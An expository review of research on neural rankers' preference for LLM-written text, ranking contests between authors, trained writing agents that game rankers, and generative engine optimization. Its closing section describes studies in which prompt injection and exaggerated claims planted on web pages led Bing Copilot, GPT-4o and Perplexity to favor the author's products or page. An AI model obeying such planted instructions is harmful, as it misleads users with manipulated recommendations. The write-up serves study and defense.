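Machine-written style runs through a whole text, so researchers test its effect with matched pairs rather than by adding it to a passage, as they can with a repeated word. A language model rewrites a human-written passage, keeping its meaning, and a ranker scores both versions for the same query. If the ranker responds only to meaning, each version should score higher about half the time. Researchers call it source bias when a ranker consistently scores the machine's version higher.

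The term and the design come from Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2 and ChatGPT each rewrite the 5,183 scientific abstracts in SciFact, a dataset whose queries are scientific claims. Llama 2 also rewrote 109,739 Wikipedia passages. The models never saw the queries, so they couldn't deliberately add the query's words. The researchers then mixed the originals and rewrites into one collection and gave each rewrite the relevance label of its original.

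The comparison is fair only if the rewrites keep the meaning. To check, the researchers and their colleagues rated 50 sets from each dataset, each containing a query, an original text and its rewrite, without knowing which text was which. By majority vote, they judged the two versions equally relevant in 100% of the SciFact sets and 98% of the Wikipedia sets, and equally well written in 86% and 90%, though they often disagreed about writing quality.

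### What the cross-encoders preferred

The usual measure of source bias compares two nDCG values from the same ranked list. For *H*, only human-written passages count as relevant, and for *M*, only machine-written ones do:

$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{H-M}{(H+M)/2}\times100\%$$

With Llama 2's rewrites in the collection, the MiniLM cross-encoder put a relevant human abstract first for 21.3% of the SciFact claims and a relevant rewrite first for 32.7%. Relative Δ is the difference (−11.4 points) divided by the mean (27.0), or −42.2%. That figure can make the gap seem larger than it is: when a relevant passage came first, it was a rewrite 61% of the time.

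*Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 16 datasets, all rewritten by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table converts its first-place results into the percentage of first places that went to machine-written text, where 50% means no preference. Both cross-encoders reranked the top 100 passages from BM25.

| Ranker | SciFact, Llama 2 | SciFact, ChatGPT | Average of 16 Cocktail datasets |
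|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 44.0% | 50.0% | 44.5% |
| MiniLM | 60.6% | 66.1% | 58.2% |
| MonoT5-base | 66.8% | 64.9% | 57.3% |

The preference for machine-written text is common but varies by dataset. MiniLM's machine-written share ranged from 41% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two passages to answer, to 82% on a set of 49 debate questions. MiniLM favored human text on two of the 16 datasets, and MonoT5-base on three. BM25 leaned toward human text on average, perhaps because people wrote the queries and rewriting replaces some of the words the queries share with the original texts.

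The choice of first-stage retriever had little effect on the machine-written share after reranking. When Cocktail replaced BM25 with DRAGON, a dense retriever, the first-stage share rose from 44.5% to 59.0%, but the share after reranking rose only from 58.2% to 59.1% with MiniLM and from 57.3% to 58.4% with MonoT5-base. Cocktail describes this as bias spreading from one stage to the next, but the rerankers' own preferences seem to have mattered far more.

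A 58 to 42 split against the original version gives an author a small advantage. Inserting the query had a much larger effect in Tamber and Lin's tests, but the results aren't directly comparable because the matched test doesn't measure how many places a rewritten page would gain in a ranking with other authors' pages.

### Shared architecture and low perplexity

Dai, Zhou and colleagues suggested that neural rankers favor machine-written text because rankers and language models have similar transformer architectures and early training. They did not test this by varying the architecture. Other teams have since found opposite preferences in rankers with the same architecture but different training, so architecture can't be the whole explanation.

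A more specific proposal is that rankers give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning more predictable text. Language models tend to choose probable words, so their rewrites are usually more predictable than the originals. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which the dense retriever ANCE scored higher. Across temperatures, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

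Temperature could also change a passage's meaning slightly, so Wang and colleagues tried to isolate perplexity with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the second predicts the ranker's score from that predicted perplexity. Because authorship has only two values, the estimate reduces to a ratio of two gaps:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\text{mean machine score}-\text{mean human score}}{\text{mean machine perplexity}-\text{mean human perplexity}}$$

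If rewriting raises the average score by 0.2 and lowers the average perplexity by 4, the estimate is −0.05 per unit of perplexity. The estimate would be the same if the scores had risen because the rewrites were shorter or better organized. The method assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity, which is the point in dispute. Even under that assumption, the effect was negative and statistically significant in only 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset.

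Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect the effect. They show that, in a simplified dense retriever, an edit that makes a passage's words easier to predict also raises the passage's similarity to a relevant query. The proof assumes that training for retrieval preserves the link between the model's vectors and its word predictions.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested the perplexity explanation by attaching a word-prediction layer from BERT to trained retrievers and measuring how predictable the two versions of a passage were under each retriever. If low perplexity raised scores, the more predictable version should have scored higher in well over half of the comparisons. It did so in near 50% of them, and for Contriever on SciFact the rate was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% after. However,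 a prediction layer made for the original BERT may fit a retrained model poorly, which would make these perplexities unreliable.

### Training on relevance labels

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* that rankers learn the preference from their training labels. They tested 13 dense retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail datasets. Five were trained mainly on relevance labels such as those in MS MARCO, five were general-purpose embedding models trained on a mixture of tasks, and three were trained on text without human relevance labels.

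Their measure, ΔNDSR@5, looks at who wrote the top five passages:

$$\Delta NDSR@5=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}h_i w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *h* is +1 if a person wrote the passage at rank *i* and −1 if a machine did. The weights for the five ranks are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. If machines wrote the passages at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the sum is −1 − 0.63 + 0.50 − 0.43 + 0.39 = −1.17, and the score is −1.17 / 2.95 = −0.40. Unlike Relative Δ, this measure counts every passage in the top five, relevant or not.

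The five retrievers trained on relevance labels had negative scores on all 14 datasets, and 61 of the 70 results were statistically significant. The average score was about −0.10, which corresponds to a weighted split of 55% machine text to 45% human.

The other retrievers showed no common pattern. Among the general-purpose models, BCE favored human text on 12 datasets, by as much as 0.642, while GTE favored machine text on 13. SimCSE and Contriever had no relevance training. SimCSE favored human text on 13 datasets, and Contriever was evenly divided.

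This comparison is suggestive, but the groups differ in more than their labels and are not clearly separated. Xion and Nejdl report that E5's supervised training includes MS MARCO, yet the E5 model in the general-purpose group slightly favored human text on 10 of the 14 datasets.

Huang and colleagues therefore took the three retrievers that had no relevance training and trained each on MS MARCO. This is a better test because it compares the same model before and after training.

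| Retriever | On MS MARCO, before | After | Average of 14 datasets, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contriever | +0.280 | +0.012 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| E5, unsupervised version | +0.094 | −0.044 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| SimCSE | +0.384 | −0.053 | +0.17 | −0.09 |

Contriever's score on MS MARCO had one of the largest changes, and it ended close to neutral rather than favoring machine text. Of the 42 scores, 34 moved toward machine text. Training weakened an existing preference for machine text in the other eight. For instance, E5's score on a medical dataset went from −0.348 to −0.189. Training on MS MARCO seems to pull retrievers toward a mild preference for machine text, whether their initial preference for it was weaker or stronger.

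Xion and Nejdl found a similar pattern in four retrievers. After training on MS MARCO, the retrievers favored machine text in seven of eight results, though in several cases the preference had been stronger before training. This evidence is weaker because the training made some of the models much worse at retrieval. One retriever ranked a relevant passage first for 46% of SciFact claims before training but for only about 10% afterward.

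### How a ranker could learn the preference

The label-based explanation requires relevant passages in the training data to resemble machine-written text. Huang and colleagues compared MS MARCO passages marked as relevant with the rest of the collection. The marked passages had lower perplexity, by 0.21 standard deviations, and slightly rarer words, with median IDF higher by 0.05 standard deviations. Llama 2's rewrites differed from their originals in the same directions, by 0.27 standard deviations for perplexity and 0.15 for median IDF. This makes sense if annotators tend to choose clear, edited passages as good answers and the rest of the collection is rougher.

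Contrastive training, which rewards a model for scoring a marked passage above others, can turn such a difference into part of the score. Suppose *m* is a passage's meaning and *a* is a surface property such as polish. For a model that can learn any scoring function, the score that minimizes the loss is

$$s(q,d)=\ln\frac{p_{+}(m\mid q)}{p_{-}(m\mid q)}+\ln\frac{p_{+}(a\mid q,m)}{p_{-}(a\mid q,m)}+C(q)$$

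where *p*₊ is the probability among marked passages and *p*₋ is the probability among the negatives, the passages that the model learns to score lower. *C(q)* is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the order. The second term is zero only if polish is equally common among marked passages and negatives with the same meaning.

If 60% of the passages marked relevant are polished and only 40% of the negatives are, a polished passage gains ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and an unpolished one loses the same amount. This gap of 0.81 can easily determine the order of two passages that mean the same thing.

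The measured differences don't fully establish that this happens. The formula requires polish to differ between passages marked relevant and negatives *with the same meaning*, but Huang and colleagues compared the two pools overall. If some subjects attract both better writing and more relevance labels, part of the difference would disappear once meaning was held constant.

They tested the mechanism more directly by changing only the negatives used to train a BERT retriever. Some negatives were "mined": passages that a search system had ranked highly for the query but that were not marked as relevant to it. Others were passages marked as relevant to different queries, which should be about as polished as the right answers.

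| Source of negatives | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Average nDCG@5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passages relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Passages relevant to other queries, plus mined passages | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Mined passages only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| BM25's top choice among passages relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The last row matters most because it helps test whether the preference arises because mined negatives are harder to tell from the right answer. BM25 picked difficult negatives in that row too, but the preference stayed small because they came from the marked pool. This is good evidence that the contents of the negative pool cause much of the preference, but it doesn't identify which property of the text is responsible. Huang and colleagues describe relevance labels as a plausible contributor, not the sole cause.

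Perplexity alone explains little of how these retrievers score passages. For the five retrievers trained on relevance labels, its correlation with the score was between −0.033 and −0.021 across about 57.6 million query-passage pairs. Perplexity therefore accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores (the square of −0.033).

This is consistent with the correlations below −0.8 that Wang and colleagues reported, because they compared averages over whole sets of rewrites, where most differences between individual passages cancel out. A weak influence could also matter in a matched test, since the two versions have nearly the same meaning and probably similar scores. Perplexity may therefore be a minor cause, or it may only correlate with another feature of polished text that is the cause.

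The two 2026 studies report opposite results for retrievers trained on Natural Questions. Huang and colleagues found that a retriever trained only on this data favored machine text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263. Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on a version of the same data, and all four favored human text.

A likely reason is that Xion and Nejdl tested these retrievers on the collection used to train them. The models had probably seen many of the human-written passages during training but none of the rewrites. When Xion and Nejdl trained on Llama 2's rewrites instead, Contriever switched to strongly preferring the rewrites. A preference for familiar text would explain both results, and we could infer little from it about how a ranker treats new pages.

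### Shorter or better?

Rewriting can change a text's length as well as its style. The Cocktail rewrites are mostly shorter than the originals, by up to about 19%, and some dense retrievers favor short passages. Huang and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5, write longer versions that kept the meaning. With these versions, the average score of the five retrievers trained on relevance labels moved from about −0.10 to −0.05. The retrievers still favored machine text on most datasets, so brevity isn't the only cause, but it may account for a good part of the original effect. How much is uncertain, because the longer versions came from a different language model and their length put them at a disadvantage.

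A machine rewrite may also be better than the original passage. Dai, Zhou and colleagues analyzed vectors of the texts and concluded that machine-written versions have more focused meaning and less noise. If so, ranking them higher might be correct. The raters saw no overall improvement in writing quality, but 50 sets per dataset are too few to rule out a small improvement, and the rankers' average preference is also small.

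Even if the preference is a mistake, it harms the searcher only if polished wording helps a less accurate page outrank a better one. A test that compares texts with the same meaning can't measure whether this happens.

In *Cocktail*, more accurate neural rankers tended to favor machine text more, with a correlation of −0.77 between accuracy and Relative Δ. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which better language modeling improves ranking but makes a retriever more sensitive to perplexity. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest the trade-off is avoidable. The general-purpose model BGE was more accurate than ANCE on 13 of 14 datasets, yet its average preference was −0.01, compared with −0.11 for ANCE.

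### LLM rerankers and newer text

Most of the evidence on causes comes from dense retrievers. The label explanation probably extends to cross-encoders, since many learn from the same MS MARCO labels, often with the same kind of loss. MiniLM and MonoT5 favor machine text, which fits this explanation. But these studies did not measure a cross-encoder before and after relevance training or vary its negative examples, so the cause in rerankers is still an inference.

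LLM rerankers may also favor text written by themselves or by a closely related model. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) tested this self-preference with GPT and LLaMA models. Under an ordinary evaluation prompt, both significantly favored their own passages over human ones on two datasets. The researchers then simulated pointwise reranking by asking the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how suitable each passage was for answering a question. Self-preference fell considerably, especially for GPT, but remained strong in one of the tests on Natural Questions. The wording of a reranker's prompt may therefore affect self-preference as much as the choice of model does.

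In *AIs Favoring AIs*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other language models choose between two products or two academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. They concluded that the models favor machine-written descriptions. This is relevant to shopping agents, but choosing a product is a different task from judging whether a passage answers a query.

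Neither experiment shows whether a model favors text from its own family or machine text in general. To find out, researchers would need to give several LLM rerankers the same passages rewritten by several model families. A GPT reranker with a family preference would rank GPT's rewrites above Llama's, and a Llama reranker would do the reverse.

Wang and colleagues tested six dense retrievers on SciFact's abstracts mixed with rewrites from four models, and measured Relative Δ for the top three places. Averaged over the retrievers, it was −13.6% for Llama 2, −11.3% for GPT-3.5, −7.4% for Mistral and −4.4% for GPT-4. One retriever slightly favored human text over GPT-4's. The effect was smallest for GPT-4, the most capable of the four, which could mean that text from better models has fewer of the traits that rankers favor, but four generators on one dataset are too few to establish a trend.

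The preference persisted for rewrites by Qwen3-32B, an open model released in 2025. Huang and colleagues tested the five retrievers trained on relevance labels on its rewrites of five of the datasets, and all 25 scores favored machine text. The average score was about −0.09, compared with −0.12 for Llama 2's rewrites on the same datasets. When they removed the component of each passage's vector that separates machine from human text, the preference shrank in 23 of the 25 cases.

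These experiments used no text from models released in 2026. The machine texts were plain rewrites by models that had no information about the query or the ranker, but an author who wants to rank highly can give a language model both the query and the pages that currently rank first.

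## Ranking contests between authors and trained writing agents

When an author rewrites a page to rank higher, rivals can respond by rewriting theirs. Experiments that edit one passage and leave the others fixed miss this response. Researchers study it through ranking contests, in which several authors compete repeatedly for the same query, and through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) surveys both approaches, focusing on legitimate "white hat" edits rather than spam.

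### The repeated game

*CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for these contests, describes the usual rules. The organizer gives every author a starting document for one query. In each round, all the authors edit their documents and a ranker sorts them. Before the next round, each author sees the new order and can read the rival documents, but doesn't see the scores or learn how the ranker works.

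An author whose page on storing cooked rice ranks third can compare it with the top-ranked page. But they can't tell whether the top-ranked page came first because it gives the storage time in its opening sentence or because it repeats "cooked rice" five times.

### Why ranking by relevance can backfire

The probability ranking principle tells a search engine to sort documents by their estimated probability of being relevant. For a fixed collection, this is the best policy under fairly mild conditions. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that it can be a poor policy once authors respond to the rankings. In their example, a web page has some sections on a popular subject and others with information found nowhere else. If the page ranks low for the popular subject, its author may delete the unique sections to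 make the page look more focused.

An invented example illustrates the harm. Suppose 75% of searches are about storing rice and 25% are about a rare variety. One page covers only storage, and a second splits its text evenly between the two subjects. As in the researchers' model, only the top page earns a reward, and both the reward and the searcher's benefit equal the share of that page that is on topic.

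The mixed page loses every storage search and earns an average of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 per search. If its author deletes the section on the rare variety, the two pages tie and each wins half of the storage searches. This raises the author's average to 0.375 but lowers the average benefit to searchers from 0.875 to 0.75, because no page covers the rare variety any more.

Neither author can now do better by changing only their own page, so the game is in a Nash equilibrium. The best possible arrangement, with one page on each subject, would give searchers a total benefit of 1. The *price of anarchy* is the best possible total benefit divided by the total benefit in the worst equilibrium, here 1 / 0.75 = 1.33.

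Ben Basat and colleagues found that ranking by relevance is optimal by this measure if every document covers a single topic and every author writes equally well on all topics, but not if documents can cover several topics or authors are better at some topics than others. In several of these latter cases, a partly random ranking serves searchers better. One likely reason is that an author whose page covers several topics is less inclined to narrow it to one if the page sometimes ranks first.

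The model assumes that the search engine has access to each document's true relevance, and much of the analysis covers only two authors. A real reranker makes mistakes that authors can learn to exploit. Kurland and Tennenholtz therefore question the retrieval axiom that more query words should raise a document's score, since an author in a contest may add those words only to rank higher.

### When the edits settle down

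A ranking contest may not reach an equilibrium. Nash proved that a game with a finite number of players and actions always has one if players can choose their actions at random, but there may be none in which each author settles on one fixed document. *The Search for Stability* (2023) considers authors who want to rank first but also to stay close to their original text. When documents are ranked by relevance, these games often fail to reach a stable set of documents. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), an equilibrium also may not exist when authors write one document for several queries.

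For a single query, theory suggests the simple strategy of copying the last winner. The theory assumes a "single-peaked" ranker, whose score rises as a document approaches some ideal and falls as the document moves past it. Suppose authors don't know the ideal number of uses of "rice", and a page with six uses beats a page with three. If the loser also uses the word six times, it will score as well as the last winner, while nine uses might overshoot the ideal.

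*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) showed that copying past winners is an equilibrium for authors who want to minimize their worst possible regret. Regret is the difference between an author's result and the best they could have achieved had they known the ranker. Several word-counting formulas are single-peaked, but a neural reranker may have many peaks, in which case a partial copy of the winner could score worse than the author's original page.

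### Students who copied the winners

Raifer and colleagues also ran contests in which five or six students competed for each of 31 queries. The hidden ranker was LambdaMART, which combines hand-designed features using decision trees. As the theory predicted, the students tended to imitate documents that had ranked highly in earlier rounds.

Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries*, found that contestants who wrote for several queries at once also copied winning pages, though somewhat less strongly when they could use generative AI. Kurland and Tennenholtz call this behavior herding and warn that it can spread misinformation. If a page with a false claim wins, rivals may copy the claim because they can't tell which parts of the page raised its ranking.

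*Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) reports contests in which students edited documents to raise their ranking. The students' edits made the documents less relevant. A program entered in the same contests gained more places than the students did, without reducing relevance. It replaced one sentence at a time and had learned to balance expected rank against text quality.

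### Prompted language models against people

Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to edit a document for a higher rank while keeping it very similar to the original. Their prompts included examples of past rankings as hints about the hidden ranker. Of the 192 prompt designs tested, the best showed either whole ranked lists or pairs of documents with the higher-ranked one marked. Showing only past winners worked less well, perhaps because the model had no losing documents to compare them with.

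They measured success by *scaled promotion*, which divides the number of places gained by the largest move possible in either direction. A document that rises from fourth to second among five gains two of a possible three places, for a score of 0.67. A document already in first place can score at most zero.

The researchers first replaced single documents in old student contests with GPT-4o's edits. With LambdaMART as the ranker, GPT-4o scored 0.345 with the pairs prompt and 0.315 with the lists prompt, while the students it competed against scored about −0.09. With E5, a dense retriever, GPT-4o scored 0.241 with the pairs prompt and 0.341 with the lists prompt. The students had written their documents earlier, so they couldn't respond to GPT-4o's edits.

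In a live contest for 15 other queries, two or three students competed against one GPT-4o agent and one or two unchanging documents. The students did not know that a machine was playing. Crowd workers then judged whether each document was relevant and whether it was of acceptable quality, rather than useless or stuffed with keywords.

| Contest | Author | Scaled promotion | Acceptable quality | Relevant |
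|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairs prompt | GPT-4o | 0.098 | 82% | 80% |
| | Students | 0.029 | 93% | 64% |
| Lists prompt | GPT-4o | 0.050 | 91% | 80% |
| | Students | −0.013 | 73% | 66% |

The model's advantage in rank was much smaller than in the old contests. The students could now respond, and the model had probably already reached first place in some rounds, which left it no room to rise. But its documents were relevant more often than the students', so with this ranker it did not have to sacrifice relevance to compete.

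### Reinforcement Learning from Ranker Feedback

A prompted model has to work out the ranker's preferences from a few examples. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained models to write for the ranker instead. RLRF stands for Reinforcement Learning from Ranker Feedback, and the training data consists of pairs of documents, one that the ranker preferred and one that it rejected. The researchers produced these pairs in two ways:

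- *Static generation.* A language model writes a document for a query and then makes five edited versions. The ranker sorts the versions, and the top and bottom ones become a pair.
- *Dynamic generation.* Five copies of a language model compete for 30 rounds and see the rankings as they go. The top and bottom documents from one early round become a pair.

The study used 500 queries from the 2022 TREC Deep Learning track, 450 for training and 50 for testing. Each query had one round, which kept the dynamic dataset the same size as the static one. Four open models, each with fewer than ten billion parameters, wrote documents of about 150 words.

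#### How one pair changes the model

The training method is based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred document and less likely to write the rejected one. It measures both changes against the model's state before training:

$$L=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(d^{+})}{\pi_0(d^{+})}-\ln\frac{\pi(d^{-})}{\pi_0(d^{-})}\right]\right)$$

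Here *π* is the probability that the model being trained gives to a document, *π*₀ is the probability under the original model, and *d*⁺ and *d*⁻ are the preferred and rejected documents. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is 0.1. Mordo and colleagues used a variant that weights some pairs more than others.

Suppose the ranker puts one version of a page on cooked rice first and another last. The original model gives them log-probabilities of −210 and −205. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. After some training, the log-probabilities are −206 and −211. The preferred version has gained 4 and the rejected one has lost 6, so the bracket equals 10, and the loss is −ln *σ*(1) = 0.31. Training would favor the preferred version in the same way whether it gave a clearer answer or only repeated the query more often.

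#### Win rates

Each trained writer competed against four untrained ones for 30 rounds per query, with E5 as the ranker. The opponents were either copies of the same base model or a mix of different models. The win rate is the share of rounds in which a writer ranked first, so five equally skilled writers would each win 20% of rounds.

| Base model | Training pairs | Prompt | Against the same model | Against mixed models |
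|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral | Static | Pairs | 29% | 29% |
| Mistral | Static | Lists | 58% | 29% |
| Mistral | Dynamic | Pairs | 71% | 36% |
| Mistral | Dynamic | Lists | 75% | 60% |
| Gemma | Dynamic | Lists | 54% | 34% |
| Llama | Dynamic | Lists | 59% | 24% |
| Qwen | Dynamic | Lists | 49% | 33% |

The trained writer significantly beat the best untrained one in every case except Llama against mixed models, where each won 24%. The best Mistral writer won 72% of rounds against a single untrained copy and 65% against seven.

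Because dynamic pairs worked better, Mordo and colleagues conclude that a writer must learn about its opponents as well as the ranker. That may be right, but dynamic pairs also come from contests much like those in the test. This closer match between training and testing could explain part of the advantage, even if the model learned nothing about strategy.

The gains also depend on starting with a weak model. The researchers chose Mistral for the most detailed tests because it had done worst before training. In a one-round test using an old student contest, training raised Mistral's scaled promotion from −0.363 to 0.266. An untrained Gemma model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.296, so an author might do as well by switching to a larger model.

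#### Rankers the writer had not seen

A writer trained on E5 had a much smaller advantage under other rankers. Against mixed models, it won 27% of rounds with a different version of E5, 28% with Contriever and 29% with BM25. The Contriever result was not significantly better than the best untrained writer's 25%.

Training on Contriever transferred better, with win rates of 44% and 50% on the two versions of E5 and 58% on BM25. To win under BM25, the writer must have learned from Contriever, a neural ranker, to use the query's words more effectively than its rivals. This is indirect evidence that Contriever rewards some of the same surface cues as BM25.

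None of these rankers was a cross-encoder or an LLM reranker. RLRF therefore shows that a model can learn to beat first-stage retrievers, but the result may not hold for rerankers.

### Training against a cross-encoder

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap in *Led to Mislead*. They used rankings from a MiniLM cross-encoder to train models to promote a passage by adding one sentence. Unlike the contest studies, theirs has an openly adversarial setting, in which the passage might be an advertisement or misinformation.

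The researchers chose 1,000 MS MARCO queries and ten target passages for each, five ranked between 51 and 100 and five at the bottom of a list of 1,000. The language model Qwen3-32B read the query, the target and the five top-ranked passages, then suggested sentences to add to the target. A program tried each sentence at different positions and reranked the result. If no version reached the top ten, the model received its best attempts and revised them, for up to five rounds.

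The beginning of the passage was the best position for about two thirds of the targets, which agrees with the insertion tests. The researchers kept only the most successful examples and used those from 800 queries to train two larger writers, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. They then applied DPO, pairing the best sentence that reached the top ten with the best one that did not.

They tested the writers on the other 200 queries, including 125 for which the original process had not produced a big enough gain. The table shows how often the Llama-based writer got a passage into the top ten.

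| Ranker | Type | Passages from ranks 51–100 | Passages from the bottom five |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MiniLM | Cross-encoder, used in training | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| ELECTRA | Cross-encoder | 43.1% | 17.0% |
| DistilRoBERTa | Cross-encoder | 43.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Dense retriever | 27.6% | 4.6% |
| RankZephyr | Listwise LLM reranker | 19.0% | 5.6% |

The success rates barely fell on the other two cross-encoders, which were also trained on MS MARCO. An author could therefore practice on a public cross-encoder and expect much of the gain to carry over to a similar hidden one. Success rates were lower on RankZephyr, but 41.1% of the passages in the easier group still reached its top ten on queries from the 2019 TREC track.

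DPO contributed much of the effect. Before DPO, the Llama-based writer got only 25.6% of the easier passages and 9.2% of the harder ones into MiniLM's top ten.

Bigdeli and colleagues still use the ranker when they apply their trained writer, although they describe the writer as needing no further access to it. They retrieve the top passages with the ranker, try several sentences in each position, and keep whichever version ranks best. The MiniLM figures therefore reflect trial and error as well as training, and an author who had to publish the first draft would probably do worse.

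There were also no rival authors. Only ten passages can be in the top ten, so if thirty authors each used this method on a passage for the same query, at least twenty would miss it. When Mordo and colleagues entered several RLRF-trained writers in one contest, the documents became more alike and their scores did not change significantly. A writer that can win 60% of rounds against untrained rivals will average 20% in a contest among five equally good writers.

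### Better documents or only higher scores?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start to optimize for it. A ranker's score is a measure of relevance, so it can work badly on pages that authors have revised to raise it, even if it works well on pages whose authors ignore it.

Suppose a page's score is its usefulness plus the strength of some surface cue, and the two vary independently and by the same amount. Across ordinary pages, the score then has a 0.71 correlation with usefulness, so it is a fairly good guide. If competition makes all the pages equally useful, only the cue still varies, and the same ranker puts the page with the strongest cue first even though it is no more useful than the others.

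The RLRF contests show signs of this. In three contests with Mistral writers, three crowd workers judged documents by the trained writer and by one untrained rival. The relevance score is the average number of workers, out of three, who called a document relevant.

| Training pairs and opponents | Round | Win rate, trained / untrained | Relevance, trained / untrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Static, mixed models | 1 | 50% / 12% | 2.73 / 1.83 |
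| | 30 | 22% / 20% | 2.97 / 2.80 |
| Dynamic, same model | 1 | 88% / 2% | 2.73 / 1.83 |
| | 30 | 72% / 14% | 2.23 / 2.30 |
| Dynamic, mixed models | 1 | 68% / 6% | 2.73 / 1.83 |
| | 30 | 66% / 6% | 2.80 / 2.77 |

In round 1, the trained writer won more often and its documents were more relevant. By round 30, the difference in relevance had nearly disappeared, but the writers trained on dynamic pairs still won most rounds. Their lead therefore came from something that improved their ranking but not their judged relevance.

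The improvement could still have been real, because three yes-or-no judgments can't separate a good answer from an excellent one, and a small difference could go unnoticed with only 50 queries per contest. The workers also agreed with each other least in the contest where relevance fell to 2.23.

Even the trained writer's early advantage may only mean that it made the documents less bad than the other writer did. Every contest began with a document that all three assessors had judged relevant, and both writers' round 1 versions scored lower. Some of the drop may be noise, because documents chosen for a perfect score tend to score slightly lower when other people judge them.

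Bardas et al. and Mordo et al. also measured faithfulness, using a model to estimate how many sentences in the edited document follow from the original. In the one-round test, the RLRF-trained Mistral scored 0.41, its untrained version 0.35 and the students 0.79. Training for rank did not make the writer less faithful, but many of its sentences still had no support in the original. The untrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.94 while gaining slightly more places than the trained Mistral, so a high rank doesn't require unfaithful edits. The measure doesn't distinguish useful new facts from invented ones, since neither follows from the original.

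*Led to Mislead* shows most clearly that a document's score can rise without the document getting better, because its rules barred added sentences from answering the query. In one example, a passage about tax forms for employees of religious congregations rose from 72nd to 4th for a query on how to fill out an income tax return. The added sentence said only that people should review each section carefully.

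The rules also required at least five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and the top-ranked passages. Bigdeli and colleagues present this as a check on coherence, but it also makes the sentence a fluent form of keyword stuffing. The ban on answers did not always work, since one published sentence for the query "what is oxycodone" calls the drug a prescribed opioid. Some promoted passages may therefore have become slightly more useful.

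The edited passages kept all the original text and scored about as well as the originals on automatic tests of grammar and fluency. These results show that the additions were hard to notice, but the researchers did not ask people whether the promoted passages answered the query.

The outcome depends partly on what the training rewards. In *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to rewrite documents with access only to a retriever's rankings, but they used labeled queries to decide which changes were good. The reward rises if a rewrite improves nDCG for queries the document is relevant to and falls if it pushes better results down for other queries, so stuffing a page with popular terms would be a poor strategy.

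Average nDCG@5 on computer code and scanned documents rose from 0.58 to 0.68 with one of OpenAI's embedding models as the retriever. This approach suits the owner of a whole collection, who wants every query to find the right document, but an author competing for customers has no reason to accept a penalty for appearing in the wrong results. The reward also has a loophole, because each rewrite keeps the original document's relevance labels even if the model has added something false.

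## Following manipulated pages through retrieval, reranking and the answer

A page that can outscore other pages in a reranker must first be retrieved, and must then influence the language model that writes the answer. Many studies of generative engine optimization (GEO) test only that last step. They give the language model a fixed set of pages that includes the manipulated one, and count how often the answer favors it. The strongest attacks succeed up to about 80% of the time in these tests, but editing a page can also change whether the system retrieves it at all.

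### Attacks on pages the model already has

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, studied preference manipulation, in which text on a web page leads a language model to favor the author's product. Some of their attacks used prompt injection, text that the model treats as an instruction, and others relied on exaggerated claims. They advertised fictitious cameras on their own website and asked Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from established brands. Bing recommended the fictitious cameras 34.0% of the time before the attack and 59.4% after it. The real cameras were recommended slightly less often after the attack (57.9%). When two fictitious cameras competed, the attack made one 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as the other.

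Bing was a live product, but the questions named the researchers' website because its new pages would not have ranked for an ordinary search. Nestaas and colleagues assumed that an attacker would get the page retrieved by other means. They came closer to a full test with their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked in the top five for a search on the laboratory's web address, though few others compete for that search. After they added an instruction in a footnote, GPT-4o and Perplexity described the page as the most reliable source about the laboratory.

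The team also found a prisoner's dilemma among four competing sellers. Each seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but all of them got fewer recommendations when everyone attacked. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks.

### Seven attacks in a full pipeline

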